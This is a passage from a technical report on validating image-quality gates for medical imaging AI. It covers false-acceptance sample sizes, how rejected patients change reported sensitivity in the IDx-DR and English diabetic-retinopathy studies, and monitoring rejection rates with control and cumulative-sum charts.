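- a duplicate, such as two pictures of the right eye labelled as right and left
- a damaged file, such as an empty one, one cut off halfway or a CT scan with missing slices
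- a good image with a header that belongs to a different scan.

Such files turn up in ordinary practice. Of the 3,514 photographs that Nderitu and colleagues sampled, 253 (7.2%) didn't show the retina. Operators had been told to photograph the front of the eye when they couldn't photograph the retina. The researchers removed these photographs before testing, which made sense for a study of gradability, but a finished gate would have to reject them.

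The wrong images also have to be realistic, because a gate that rejects a blank field may still accept a sharp X-ray of a hand. The MedGemma gate rejected all 60 non-radiographs in its audit, but these included blank fields and artificial noise. With the alternative instructions, the model accepted five of them until the researchers added a simple rule against flat images.

The gate can also fail to return a decision because it crashes, loses its connection or takes too long. The classifier's result must then stay hidden, but a programming choice can release it. For example, if a program counts defects and treats a missing count as zero, a crash gives the same count as a perfect image. The developer should test for this by stopping the gate, delaying its reply, and making it return an empty answer, an impossible score or the previous patient's score. In each case, the clinic should see a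 message that the check failed, and no disease result.

Shahriar, Sayem and colleagues (2026), in *SkinAgent AI*, deliberately caused 11 service failures in an app that analyses photographs of faces and gives skincare advice. The app responded safely in eight cases. In the other three, an outside service timed out and the app didn't give the planned fallback response. The app didn't invent a result in any of the 11 cases, but a developer of a medical system would have to fix how it handles timeouts and repeat the test.

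The same app's quality gate has three outcomes: pass, warning and fail. Shahriar and colleagues report no false acceptance or false rejection rate for it. Anyone measuring these rates has to count a warning as an acceptance, because the app still analyses the image.

Missing answers belong in the results too. MedGemma gave replies that the software couldn't read for 78 of 2,297 genuine X-rays (3.4%). The researchers kept those images in the total and didn't count them as passes. If they had dropped them, the overall pass rate would have risen from 74.7% to 77.4%, but the clinic would still have had 78 images without a decision.

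### How many unsuitable images are enough

A test with no false acceptances doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none among n independent unsuitable images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 images, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.99%. At least 299 images are needed to bring the limit below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives a quick approximation. Shahriar and colleagues report zero counts this way for their safety tests, with an upper limit of 1.24% for no violations in 240 cases and 6.44% for none in 45. For the 60 non-radiographs, the formula gives 4.9%. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* reports 6.02% because it uses a two-sided interval and a different method.

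The test needs many more images if the gate makes even one mistake. To keep the limit at 1%, the developer needs 473 images if the gate wrongly accepts one of them, and 628 if it wrongly accepts two. The developer has to choose the number of images before testing, because adding more after each failure until the result looks good makes the limit invalid.

A good gate can also fail the test. If its actual false acceptance rate is 0.5%, half the permitted limit, it has only a 22% chance of rejecting all 299 images. At an actual rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A developer who expects occasional errors should plan a larger test that allows for some.

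A limit of 1% may be unrealistic for ordinary quality defects, given that two ophthalmologists disagreed on a third of the images one of them had rejected. It is better suited to clear-cut faults, such as an image of the wrong organ. For borderline quality, a developer might aim for 10%. A test with 103 unsuitable images would support that limit if the gate accepted no more than five of them. Each claim about a particular device or defect needs its own set of images, so a 1% claim for each of three cameras requires about 900 images in total.

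All these numbers assume independent images, and several images from one patient aren't independent. The special controls that the FDA set for retinal diagnostic software forbid developers to assume independence in that situation without good reason. A common correction divides the number of images by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between the gate's decisions on images of the same patient. It is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The table applies the correction to 300 unsuitable images with no false acceptances.

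| Patients × images each | Upper limit, ρ = 0 | Upper limit, ρ = 0.5 | Upper limit, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 100 × 3 | 0.99% | 1.98% | 2.95% |
| 60 × 5 | 0.99% | 2.95% | 4.87% |
| 30 × 10 | 0.99% | 5.3% | 9.5% |

In the IDx-DR repeatability study, ρ for rejections is about 0.44, based on the counts. With ten sets per person, the correction factor is 5, so the 240 sets provide about as much information about the rejection rate as 48 independent sets. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single person.

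When a test produces no false acceptances, the developer can't estimate ρ, because every decision was the same. It is safest to assume that ρ is 1 and count patients instead of images. Three hundred unsuitable photographs then support a limit of 9.5% if they come from 30 patients, or the 1% that the developer wanted if they come from 300.

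## Testing the gate and the classifier together on patients

A gate can agree with expert graders on nearly every image and still not help patients, because the classifier might have handled the rejected images well. Final rejection increases disease detection only if the fallback detects more of the rejected cases than the classifier would have. To check this, the developer needs to know how the classifier performs on rejected images.

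### Running the classifier on rejected images

A study can test the gate and the classifier together by running the classifier on every image, including those the gate rejects, and keeping the results for rejected images out of patients' care.

1. Fix the versions and thresholds of the gate and the classifier.
2. Enrol consecutive patients and follow the clinic's normal retake rules. Patients whose images are finally rejected go to the fallback as usual.
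3. Save every image, including the ones that staff replaced with a retake.
4. Run the classifier on all of them with the gate switched off, and hide these results from staff and patients.
5. Give every patient the same reference examination, whatever the gate decided. The examiners shouldn't know the gate's decision or the classifier's result.
6. Compare the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on accepted and rejected images.

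The fifth step costs the most, because rejected patients need an eye examination or photographs from a better camera. Clinicians should get the reference result promptly, because some rejected patients will have serious disease. The fourth step may need the vendor's help, since many products return no disease result for rejected images.

Saving the replaced images matters because much of a gate's benefit comes from the retakes it prompts. In an invented example, 1,000 people with a disease attend screening, and 200 of them have a poor first photograph. The classifier finds 90% of cases on good photographs and 50% on poor ones. Without a gate, it finds 720 + 100 = 820 people. With a gate, staff retake the 200 poor photographs and 150 become good. The classifier then finds 855 of 950 people, and a fallback that finds 60% of the other 50 adds 30, for 885 in total.

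The gate accounts for a gain of 65 patients, 60 of them through retakes. A study that kept only the final photographs would miss those 60, because it could only compare the fallback with the classifier on the last 50 people, where the gain is five. The figure of 65 is probably too high, though, because operators without a gate would notice and retake some bad photographs themselves.

### Retinograd-AI and the genes behind poor images

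*Retinograd-AI* (Naik, Al-Khuzaei and colleagues, 2024) reports part of this comparison for inherited retinal dystrophies, which are genetic diseases of the retina. It describes a gate for autofluorescence images, which record the faint glow of the retina itself. Naik and colleagues trained the gate on 2,445 images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that experts had labelled as gradable or ungradable. On 133 further images, the gate accepted 4 of the 21 ungradable ones (19%) and rejected 8 of the 112 gradable ones (7%). Its agreement with the graders (a kappa of 0.69) equalled their average agreement with one another.

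Naik and colleagues then applied the gate to 136,631 images from 4,554 patients and compared its decisions with the accuracy of Eye2Gene, a classifier that predicts which gene causes a patient's disease. Eye2Gene ranked the correct gene among its five most likely for 69.2% of accepted images and 39.0% of rejected ones. When they divided the images into five groups by quality score, accuracy was higher in the groups with higher scores.

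A gap of 30 points shows that the gate's score is associated with the classifier's errors, which a test against human labels can't show. It doesn't prove Naik and colleagues' conclusion that image quality has a significant impact on the classifier's performance, because the accepted and rejected images came from patients with different mixes of diseases. The gate accepted 93.9% of images from patients with variants in the gene PRPH2, but only 28.6% from patients with variants in RDH12, which cause disease early in life.

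The invented example below shows how this could produce a gap even if image quality had no effect. The classifier is right on 75% of images for gene A and 30% for gene B, whether or not the gate accepts them.

| | Accepted images | Right on accepted | Rejected images | Right on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 900 | 675 (75%) | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| Gene B | 400 | 120 (30%) | 600 | 180 (30%) |
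| Both genes | 1,300 | 795 (61%) | 700 | 255 (36%) |

The combined gap is 25 points, even though the classifier is equally accurate on accepted and rejected images within each gene. Real images are unlikely to be this extreme, but some of the 30 points could have the same cause. Comparing accepted and rejected images within each gene would remove this problem. Comparing an accepted and a rejected image of the same eye would be better still, and the hospital probably has many such pairs, since it has an average of 30 images per patient.

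What the clinic should do depends on the cause of the gap. If the cause is blur, a retake may help. If the disease has destroyed so much of the retina that the usual landmarks are missing, a retake will look the same, and the gate will keep rejecting images from the patients with the worst disease. Children are also at risk of being excluded, since the gate accepted only 45.2% of images from patients under 15.

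The figures are also per image. A patient whose first image is rejected may have a good one from the same visit, so accuracy per patient could be higher or lower. Coverage is also hard to work out, because the gate accepted 83.4% of images from men and 90.6% from women but no more than 84.3% in any age group, and those percentages are difficult to reconcile. If coverage was about 80%, rejecting the other 20% raised accuracy from about 63% to 69%, and the clinic lost correct answers on two-fifths of the rejected images.

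A similar comparison by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, found that a classifier for drusen missed far more cases on photographs rated poor in quality. Both studies compared errors on stored images and didn't follow patients whose images were rejected to a diagnosis. The results support using the gate's score, but they don't show that a clinic with the gate would find more disease.

### The IDx-DR trial, counted in different ways

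In the trial of IDx-DR, the retinal screening system described earlier, patients whose images were rejected did receive a reference diagnosis. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 892 completed it, according to the FDA's summary as reproduced by Innolitics. After the newly trained operator had obtained a final output from IDx-DR, a professional photographer dilated each participant's pupils and took wide stereo photographs of their eyes with a different camera. Three readers graded these photographs without seeing the IDx-DR output, and the majority grade became the reference diagnosis.

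This made a diagnosis possible even when the gate had rejected the operator's photographs. Of the 892 people, 819 had both a disease result from IDx-DR and a reference grade. The system flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. In the end, it rejected the photographs of 38 people, 10 of whom had the disease.

The published sensitivity leaves out those 38. The table shows what happens when they are counted.

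| How the 38 rejected people count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| As cleared, because nobody follows them up | 173/208 = 83.2% | 584/649 = 90.0% |
| As referred | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/649 = 85.7% |
| As an error in every case | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/649 = 85.7% |

Counting the people with rejected images as referred fits the label's instructions, but it assumes that all ten of them who have the disease go to an eye clinic and get a correct diagnosis. It also adds 28 people without the disease to the 65 whom the classifier wrongly flagged, which raises unnecessary referrals by 43%. The share of referred people who have the disease falls from 72.7% to 66.3%.

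If only some of the ten are diagnosed, sensitivity is between 83.2% and 88.0%. It would be about 84% at the 22% attendance rate mentioned earlier for young people given a standard referral.

How rejections are counted matters here because the trial had set a sensitivity threshold of 85.0%. Sensitivity is above the threshold if rejections are left out or counted as referred, and below it if they are counted as missed. The sampling uncertainty is larger than any of these differences, since the 95% confidence interval for the 87.4% runs from 81.9% to 92.9%.

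In general, if the gate rejects a share R of diseased patients and the classifier's sensitivity on the rest is s, sensitivity is

- (1 − R) × s if the rejected patients count as missed
- (1 − R) × s + R if they count as referred.

Counting rejected patients who have the disease as positive rather than negative raises sensitivity by R, the fraction of patients with the disease whom the gate rejects. In the IDx-DR trial, the gate rejected 10 of 208 people with the disease, so the difference was only 4.8 percentage points. If R were 20% and sensitivity on accepted images were still 87.4%, the two figures would be 89.9% and 69.9%. When a gate rejects many patients, the reported sensitivity therefore depends heavily on how rejections are counted, and a study should state its choice before collecting data.

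Among people who received a result, the system also flagged everyone whose retinopathy had reached level 43 on the research scale, slightly more severe than the trial's cut-off of 35. This result again covers only people whom the gate accepted. If even one of the ten rejected people had disease this severe, the share of such cases caught by the whole pathway would depend on whether that person was referred.

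The FDA's summary doesn't show whether the gate itself improved anything, because it gives no hidden classifier results for the 38. Even with those results, the trial was too small for a useful comparison, since a classifier that flagged five of ten people would have a confidence interval from 19% to 81%. A trial with the same rates would need about 8,600 participants to include 100 rejected people with the disease. Researchers could reach that number sooner by recruiting people with cataracts or small pupils and analysing them separately.

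### Two denominators and a separate worst case

The same FDA summary gives two different breakdowns of the 73 people without a full set of results. In one passage, 40 had reference photographs that the readers couldn't analyse, and 33 had an insufficient-quality result or no output from IDx-DR. In another, 35 lacked a completed reference grade and 38 had an insufficient-quality result.

| Split of the 73 | People with a reference grade | Imageability |
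|---|---|---|
| 40 without a grade, 33 without a device result | 819 + 33 = 852 | 819/852 = 96.1% |
| 35 without a grade, 38 without a device result | 819 + 38 = 857 | 819/857 = 95.6% |

The summary states that 857 people had a completed grade, but it bases the published imageability of 96.1% on 852. It seems to count the other five as failures of the reference in one passage and as failures of the device in the other.

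A difference of half a percentage point in imageability hardly matters, but the effect on sensitivity is larger because so few rejected people had the disease. If the five all had the disease and don't belong among the rejected, only five diseased people were rejected. Counting those rejections as missed cases gives a sensitivity of 173/203, or 85.2%, which is just above the 85.0% threshold instead of below it. A study can prevent this ambiguity by publishing a table that gives each participant one outcome from the device and one from the reference, with "no result" as a possible outcome for both.

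Unlike people whom the gate rejected, people without a reference grade may have received a disease result from the system, but nobody knows whether it was right. In a worst-case analysis that counts all 35 of them as having the disease, the FDA's summary reports a sensitivity of 80.7% and a specificity of 89.8%.

It doesn't give the counts behind these figures. Sensitivity would be 80.7% if IDx-DR had flagged 15 of the 35, since (173 + 15)/(198 + 35) = 80.7%. But specificity should have stayed at 89.5%, because adding people with the disease can't change it. The calculation probably included a statistical adjustment, perhaps because the trial had deliberately recruited people with poor blood sugar control.

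This worst case appears to leave out the ten diseased people whom the gate rejected. If the guess of 15 is right and those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 188/243, or 77.4%. That figure is unlikely to reflect the system's performance, because it is improbable that all 35 had the disease. Still, anyone reporting a "worst case" needs to specify which missing results it covers.

### Eight systems on the same English patients

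Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested far more patients in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025). They invited 25 vendors, and eight agreed to have their systems run on the images from every screening visit in north-east London during 2021 and 2022. Of the 202,886 visits, 201,438 had complete human grades. The vendors couldn't see those grades, and none had used the images to develop their system.

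Human graders assessed the same photographs, and the final grade for the worse eye was the reference standard. This is practical on such a scale, but the 5,622 visits (2.8%) whose photographs the graders couldn't read have no reference diagnosis for retinopathy.

A positive result in this study means that the system found retinopathy, couldn't assess the images, or failed for technical reasons. The *Supplementary appendix* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025) includes corrupted files, the wrong resolution, memory shortages and software bugs among technical failures. Counting all these results as positive suits the proposed use, in which the system clears low-risk patients and a human grades everyone else's photographs. Patients with unassessable images don't have to travel for that grading.

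Counting rejected patients as flagged can make a poor system look sensitive. For example, a system might flag 80% of diseased patients and clear 90% of healthy ones when it accepts their images, but reject half of all patients at random. Its sensitivity would then be 0.5 × 80% + 50% = 90%. Its specificity would be only 45%, so readers need both figures to judge the system.

The next table gives the results for each system. "Referable" disease means retinopathy, including disease of the macula, that is serious enough for the English programme to consider a hospital referral. In the third column, Rudnicka and colleagues also count the 5,622 ungradable visits as referable, because a human needs to look at these patients too.

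| System | Sensitivity, ungradable visits left out | Sensitivity, ungradable visits counted as referable | Positive among ungradable visits | Positive among visits without referable disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 64.9% | 44.0% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 95.9% | 39.8% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 92.3% | 77.0% | 60.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 36.2% | 13.5% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 83.7% | 69.5% |
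| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 56.0% | 25.5% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 50.9% | 19.1% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 24.6% |

The English programme requires human graders to have a sensitivity above 85%. Six of the eight systems meet that standard when ungradable visits are excluded, but only three do when they are included. The article's summary reports only the more favourable analysis, in which sensitivity ranges from 83.7% to 98.7%.

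### Patients cleared from photographs that graders couldn't read

Neither the article nor the appendix's list of tables includes a rejection rate for each system. The study pooled rejections with disease findings and technical failures, and the pooled figures can't be separated. NEC, for example, gave a positive result for 61.4% of visits at which the graders saw no retinopathy. The vendor should look at the gate if most of those results were rejections, or at the classifier if most were false findings of disease. For DRISTi, the corresponding figure rose from 18.9% among people aged 30 to 44 to 63.2% among those aged 75 or over. Cloudy eyes might explain the rise, but either the gate or the classifier could have produced it.

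The pooled figures do limit how well the gates can have worked, because a visit with a negative result can't have been a rejection. MONA gave a negative result for 63.8% of the visits that graders found ungradable, or nearly 3,600. Judged against the graders, its false acceptance rate was therefore at least 63.8%, and higher if some of its positive results were findings of disease rather than rejections. EyeArt gave a negative result for 4.1% of the ungradable visits, or about 230.

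Flagging a high percentage of ungradable visits doesn't prove that a gate is good either. NEC flagged 83.7% of them, but it also flagged 69.5% of visits without referable disease, only 14 points fewer, so much of the first figure may come from a general tendency to flag patients. EyeArt's two figures are 56 points apart, which is better evidence that it detected something unusual about the ungradable visits.

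Some of the cleared patients may have had readable photographs by the system's own standard, and the study can't show how many had retinopathy. The way vendors combined results from the two eyes may also explain part of the problem. Under the instructions from Rudnicka and colleagues, a visit should count as ungradable if any required view is missing and no good photograph of the same view exists. According to the appendix, the instructions didn't require vendors to implement the outcomes in a particular way.

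The rule for combining results from a patient's two eyes can hide an error. Suppose a man has retinopathy only in his right eye, and the gate rejects the photographs of that eye but accepts those of the left. A system that uses only the accepted photographs will report no disease. An analysis by image will exclude the right eye as ungradable and count the left as a correct negative, so it will show no errors, whereas an analysis by patient will show a missed case.

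### An eyesight test as a second check

In one sensitivity analysis, Rudnicka and colleagues also counted a visit as positive if the patient's visual acuity was 6/12 or worse. Someone with 6/12 vision can read letters at 6 metres that a person with normal sight can read at 12. The programme already measures acuity, and a cataract that spoils a photograph usually reduces acuity too.

This raised the share of ungradable visits with a positive result from 64.9% to 89.7% for DRISTi, and from 36.2% to about 80% for MONA (calculated from the published sensitivities). So a cheap test that doesn't use the photograph caught most of the ungradable visits that MONA had cleared.

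MONA's sensitivity for referable disease also rose, from 84.2% to 88.1% with ungradable visits excluded and from 75.2% to 86.5% with them included. With the acuity rule and without ungradable visits, the eight systems' sensitivities ranged from 86.9% to 99.0%, all above 85%.

The article describes the increase in positive results as slight, which is fair for NEC (73.5% to 76.8%) but not for MONA (22.8% to 35.1%). For MONA, the rule would send about 24,800 more visits to human graders. Roughly 950 of those had referable disease and 2,400 were ungradable, so about six in seven were gradable and had no referable disease.

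The benefit may also look larger than it is, because the reference standard was not fully independent of the extra check. The human graders knew each patient's acuity, and the programme requires further assessment of many patients with 6/12 vision or worse.

### When a study drops its ungradable images

The Liberian retinal camera study from the first section left ungradable images out of its accuracy analysis. The IDx-DR trial did the same for its main result, but it also reported how many people the gate had rejected and how many of them had the disease, so a reader can redo the calculation with them included.

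When a study reports only how many people it dropped, readers can still work out limits on the sensitivity. In a hypothetical study, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 diseased patients whose images were accepted, so the published sensitivity is 90%. The researchers drop another 50 patients without diagnosing them.

| Assumption about the 50 dropped patients | Diseased | Sensitivity, counted as missed | Sensitivity, counted as referred |
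|---|---|---|---|
| None has the disease | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| One in five has it | 10 | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| All have it | 50 | 60.0% | 93.3% |

The middle row would be reasonable if one in five accepted patients had the disease and the dropped patients had it at a similar rate. The two groups had similar rates in the IDx-DR trial, but assuming this would be unsafe for a disease that itself clouds the image. If a study doesn't report how many patients it dropped, readers can't calculate even these limits.

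Researchers can still publish the accuracy on accepted images, so that hospitals know how far to trust a result when the system gives one. They should report it alongside an analysis that includes everyone who came for the test.

### What a study should report

The table below lists the figures needed to judge a gate and a classifier together, with examples from the IDx-DR trial and the English comparison. Researchers should fill it in for all patients, then separately for each device, age group and level of disease severity that has enough patients. Each row should count patients rather than images.

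| Figure to report | IDx-DR trial | English comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Started, and completed | 900, and 892 | 202,886 visits, of which 201,438 had complete human grades |
| Needed at least one retake | 35.3% | Not applicable, stored images |
| Finally rejected by the gate | 38 (33 in another passage, including missing outputs) | Pooled with findings of disease |
| Technical failures, counted separately | Not separated | Pooled with findings of disease |
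| No reference diagnosis | 35 (or 40) | 5,622 ungradable visits |
| Diseased among those with a result | 198 of 819 | Not separable |
| Diseased among those rejected | 10 of 38 | Not separable |
| Classifier's hidden sensitivity and specificity on rejected images | Not given | Not given |
| Sensitivity / specificity, rejections left out | 87.4% / 89.5% | Not separable |
| Sensitivity / specificity, rejections counted as cleared | 83.2% / 90.0% | Not separable |
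| Sensitivity / specificity, rejections counted as positive | 88.0% / 85.7% | 83.7–98.7% / 30.5–86.5%, ungradable visits left out |
| Rejected patients who attended the fallback, and diseased ones it found | Not given | Not given |

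## Checking that the gate still works after deployment

A trial tests a gate with particular cameras, operators and software, which may differ from those at the hospital that buys the gate. The hospital's equipment, staff and patients will also change over the years. The hospital therefore has to test the gate on its own devices before relying on it, monitor the gate's decisions in use, and repeat the test after any important change.

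### A silent run on the hospital's own devices

In a silent run, the gate and classifier analyse the hospital's images as they arrive, but staff don't see the results and patients get their usual care. The cancer centre described earlier did this with 4,250 pathology slides. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, recommends local acceptance testing, and a silent run is one way to do it. The test images should vary in quality and come from different manufacturers, models and protocols. The hospital should also decide beforehand what performance is acceptable.

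For a gate, the run could go as follows:

1. List every device that will send images, with its software version, and check that the classifier's acceptance range includes it.
2. Run the gate and classifier silently on consecutive patients.
3. Compare the rejection rate on each device with the developer's figure.
4. Have readers judge the rejected images and a random sample of the accepted ones, without telling them what the gate decided.
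5. Send wrong and damaged files through the hospital's real network, because its software may convert images or drop header fields that the gate needs.

The third step is informative only if each device has enough examinations. If the gate rejects 4 of 100 examinations from one camera, the true rejection rate could be from 1.6% to 9.8%. If it rejects 20 of 500, the range is 2.6% to 6.1%.

A silent run can't test retakes, because operators never see the gate's messages. The hospital therefore needs a second stage in which a few operators use the gate with its messages visible. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for introducing AI in radiology, likewise puts a limited trial between offline testing and full deployment.

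### Why the trial's rejection rate is a poor guide

*AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues) followed a screening programme at seven clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Retina specialists read the photographs remotely for 18 months, and then the clinics used IDx-DR for 12 months with the same camera model and largely the same staff. The table compares the results with those of the IDx-DR trial, and does the same for AEYE-DS, the later retinal system.

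| System and setting | Eye drops | Patients or visits with a disease result |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, trial | If needed | 96.1% |
| IDx-DR, trial, before drops | No | About 76% |
| IDx-DR, seven clinics, first year | No | 63.5% (776 of 1,222) |
| IDx-DR, same clinics, second year | No | Over 70% |
| AEYE-DS, three company trials | If needed | About 99% |
| AEYE-DS, same trials, before drops | No | 88–90% |
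| AEYE-DS, one clinic | No | 95.7% (245 of 256) |

IDx-DR's rejection rate was 4% in the trial but 37% in the clinics, so a clinic relying on the trial figure would have had about nine times as many rejections as it expected. Pupil-dilating drops, which the clinics didn't use, account for about 20 of the 33 percentage points between the two rates. The clinics did have patients sit in a dark room for two minutes beforehand and let staff repeat the photographs up to four times. Differences in patients and operators may explain the rest of the gap. The acceptance rate rose above 70% after the clinics retrained their staff, so at least some of the failures came from technique.

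Many of the rejected photographs were readable. One specialist could interpret those from 88.1% of the rejected visits, and a panel of three agreed that 77.7% of the visits it reviewed were readable. Having a specialist read the rejected photographs would have spared most of these patients a referral. In one part of their paper, Dow and colleagues report that adding this step would give a result for 95.6% of all visits, which fits the single specialist's judgement. In another part they report 91.6%, which roughly fits the panel's.

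The usual comparison of AEYE-DS's 99% in trials with its 95.7% in practice is misleading because only the trials allowed eye drops. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes the trials, in which operators could make three attempts, give drops and then make three more. *Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Gil, Arad and colleagues, 2026) reports the 95.7% from a clinic in an Israeli hospital that gave no drops. That is better than the 88–90% that the trials achieved without drops. The clinic also used a newer camera, and the 95% confidence interval for its figure runs from 92.5% to 97.6%.

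The clinic did well, but clearly worse than an earlier test with the same camera. In that test, every patient got a result, more than 99% of them at the first attempt (AEYE Health, 2026). At that rate, at most two or three of the clinic's 256 patients would have needed a second attempt, but 11 never got a result. In its press release, the company nevertheless states that the clinic's result validates the earlier test.

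The 99% from the trials may be too high. In the largest trial, the published percentages and confidence intervals match 462 results among 466 people, but the table of participants lists 517. If the missing 51 lacked only a reference diagnosis, leaving them out is harmless. If the operators couldn't photograph some of them, the system produced results for fewer than 99% of participants, possibly as few as 89%. A hospital considering the system should ask the company why the 51 were left out.

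AEYE-DS also needs only one photograph per eye, while IDx-DR needs two and rejects all four if any is inadequate. If each photograph had an independent 10% chance of failing, 81% of patients would pass with two photographs and 66% with four. Photographs of the same patient tend to fail together, so the real difference is smaller, but a gate that needs more images will usually reject more patients.

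### What to record

For each examination, the hospital should record the device, operator, software versions, number of attempts, the gate's score and reason at each attempt, the final decision and the classifier's result. The hospital will struggle to explain rejections if the software doesn't give reasons for them. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to tell users when their software has rejected an image and why.

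Header fields can be unreliable for sorting a hospital's rejected X-rays by view. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that the series description named the view in only 56.5% of 22,274 X-rays, and that 2.9% of those entries would have labelled a side view as a frontal one.

Once the log can separate devices, operators and patient groups, patterns in it suggest where to look.

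| Pattern | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections rise on one camera | Dirty lens or failing flash | Clean the camera and photograph a test target |
| Rejections rise for one operator | Technique | Watch the operator at work and retrain |
| Rejections change everywhere on one day | Software update | Compare version numbers |
| Rejections rise among older patients | More cataracts, or drops no longer given | Compare patients and clinic procedure with earlier months |
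| More retakes but no more final rejections | Operators are learning what gets past the gate | Audit images accepted after several attempts |
| Rejections fall sharply | The gate is crashing or staff are bypassing it | Submit an image that the gate should reject |

The breakdown by operator probably matters more for handheld cameras. When different operators photographed the same people, the AEYE-DS results agreed 97.7% of the time on the desktop camera and 95.1% on the handheld one.

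The log also has to include rejected patients' eventual diagnoses, which can be difficult to obtain if they go elsewhere. In the Israeli clinic, 34 of the 76 patients with a positive result were examined at the hospital's retina clinic, but Gil and colleagues had no record of examinations elsewhere. Their abstract gives no outcomes for the 11 patients without a result, although AEYE Health reports that the clinic automatically referred them for an examination with drops.

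Even partial follow-up is useful. In the Bay Area programme, specialists examined 36 eyes that neither IDx-DR nor the remote reader could grade. They could assess all but one, which had a dense cataract, and found more than mild retinopathy in three of the other 35.

### A control chart for the rejection rate

The rejection rate varies from week to week by chance, so the hospital needs a rule for deciding when a change is worth investigating. A control chart plots the weekly rate and signals an alarm if it crosses either of two limits, usually three standard errors above and below the baseline. For a baseline rate p and n examinations a week, one standard error is

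√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a baseline rejection rate of 4% and 500 examinations a week, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is 0.88 percentage points, so limits three standard deviations from the baseline are about 1.4% and 6.6%. The chart therefore signals an alarm when the gate rejects 34 or more examinations in a week, or 6 or fewer. If the underlying rate stays at 4%, a false alarm occurs about once in eight years.

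An alarm limit that gives so few false alarms is slow to detect a real increase. Suppose the true rate rises to 6%, which means 30 rejections in an average week instead of 20. The weekly count would reach 34 in only about a quarter of weeks, so the average wait for an alarm would be four weeks. There is a 10% chance of no alarm in the first eight weeks, by which time the gate would have rejected about 80 more patients than usual.

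A cumulative-sum chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the excess from week to week. The hospital chooses a reference value halfway between the normal count and the count it wants to detect, here 25. It then updates a running total each week:

new total = old total + rejections − 25, or 0 if that is negative

In this example, the chart signals an alarm when the total reaches 10.

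| Week | Rejections | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | No alarm | 2 |
| 2 | 31 | No alarm | 8 |
| 3 | 29 | No alarm | 12, alarm |

None of the three weeks is unusual enough to trigger the control chart, but together they trigger the cumulative-sum chart. The next table compares how long the charts take, on average, to signal a rise.

| True rejection rate | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
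|---|---|---|
| 4% (false alarm) | About 460 weeks | About 390 weeks |
| 5% | 22 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 6% | 4 weeks | 2.7 weeks |

The cumulative-sum chart detects a rise to 5% in less than half the time, with about the same number of false alarms. A sudden large change, such as a broken camera, will trigger either chart within a week. A hospital can easily run both.

Separate charts for each device can detect faults much faster. Suppose that the 500 examinations come from ten cameras, 50 from each, and that a fault raises the rejection rate on one of them from 4% to 24%. The overall rate rises only to 6%, so the hospital-wide control chart takes four weeks on average to detect the fault. A chart for the faulty camera alone signals when there are seven or more rejections in a week, which happens in 97% of weeks while the fault lasts. However, the ten charts together produce more false alarms,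 about two a year.

These calculations assume that patients are independent and that the true rate is steady when nothing is wrong. A clinic for older patients on alternate Tuesdays, for example, could make the rate vary more than the formula allows. The hospital should therefore set the baseline from several weeks of its own data and widen the limits if the rate keeps crossing them in ordinary weeks. It also needs a new baseline after a deliberate improvement, such as the retraining in the Bay Area clinics.

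### Why a steady or falling rate can be bad news

The rejection rate doesn't show how many unsuitable images the gate accepts. In an invented example, 25 of a clinic's 500 weekly examinations are unsuitable. At first, the gate rejects 20 of these and no suitable ones. After an update, it rejects only 13 of the 25, along with 7 suitable ones. The rejection rate is still 4%, but the gate now accepts 12 unsuitable examinations a week instead of 5.

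An unusually low rejection rate deserves as much attention as a high one. The operators may have improved, but new camera software may also be sharpening blurred photographs enough to pass, or a failed quality check may now count as a pass. The Punjab gate described in the first section rejected 0.6% of eyes, although graders found 7.3% ungradable. The control chart detects such a fall slowly. If the true rate halves from 4% to 2%, the weekly count is 6 or fewer in only about one week in eight. A second cumulative sum that tracks falls would detect the change sooner.

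The hospital can find false acceptances only by examining accepted images. Each month, it could draw a random sample of these images and have readers judge them against the written quality standard, with some rejected images mixed in so that the readers don't expect every image to be good. The sample should contain one examination per patient.

The sample size depends on the change the hospital wants to detect. Suppose 2% of accepted examinations are normally unsuitable and a rise to 5% would be serious. A monthly audit of 200 examinations, about a tenth of the clinic's total, would find 4 unsuitable ones on average at 2% and 10 at 5%. If the hospital investigates whenever an audit finds 8 or more, it will have a false alarm in 5% of months while the rate is 2%, and will detect the rise in 79% of months once the rate is 5%. Measuring a 5% rate to within two percentage points would take about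 460 examinations.

An audit of this size gives little information about individual devices. If the 200 examinations come equally from ten cameras, finding no unsuitable examinations among one camera's 20 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The hospital can audit one or two cameras thoroughly each month, in rotation, and include extra images from any that it has just repaired or updated.

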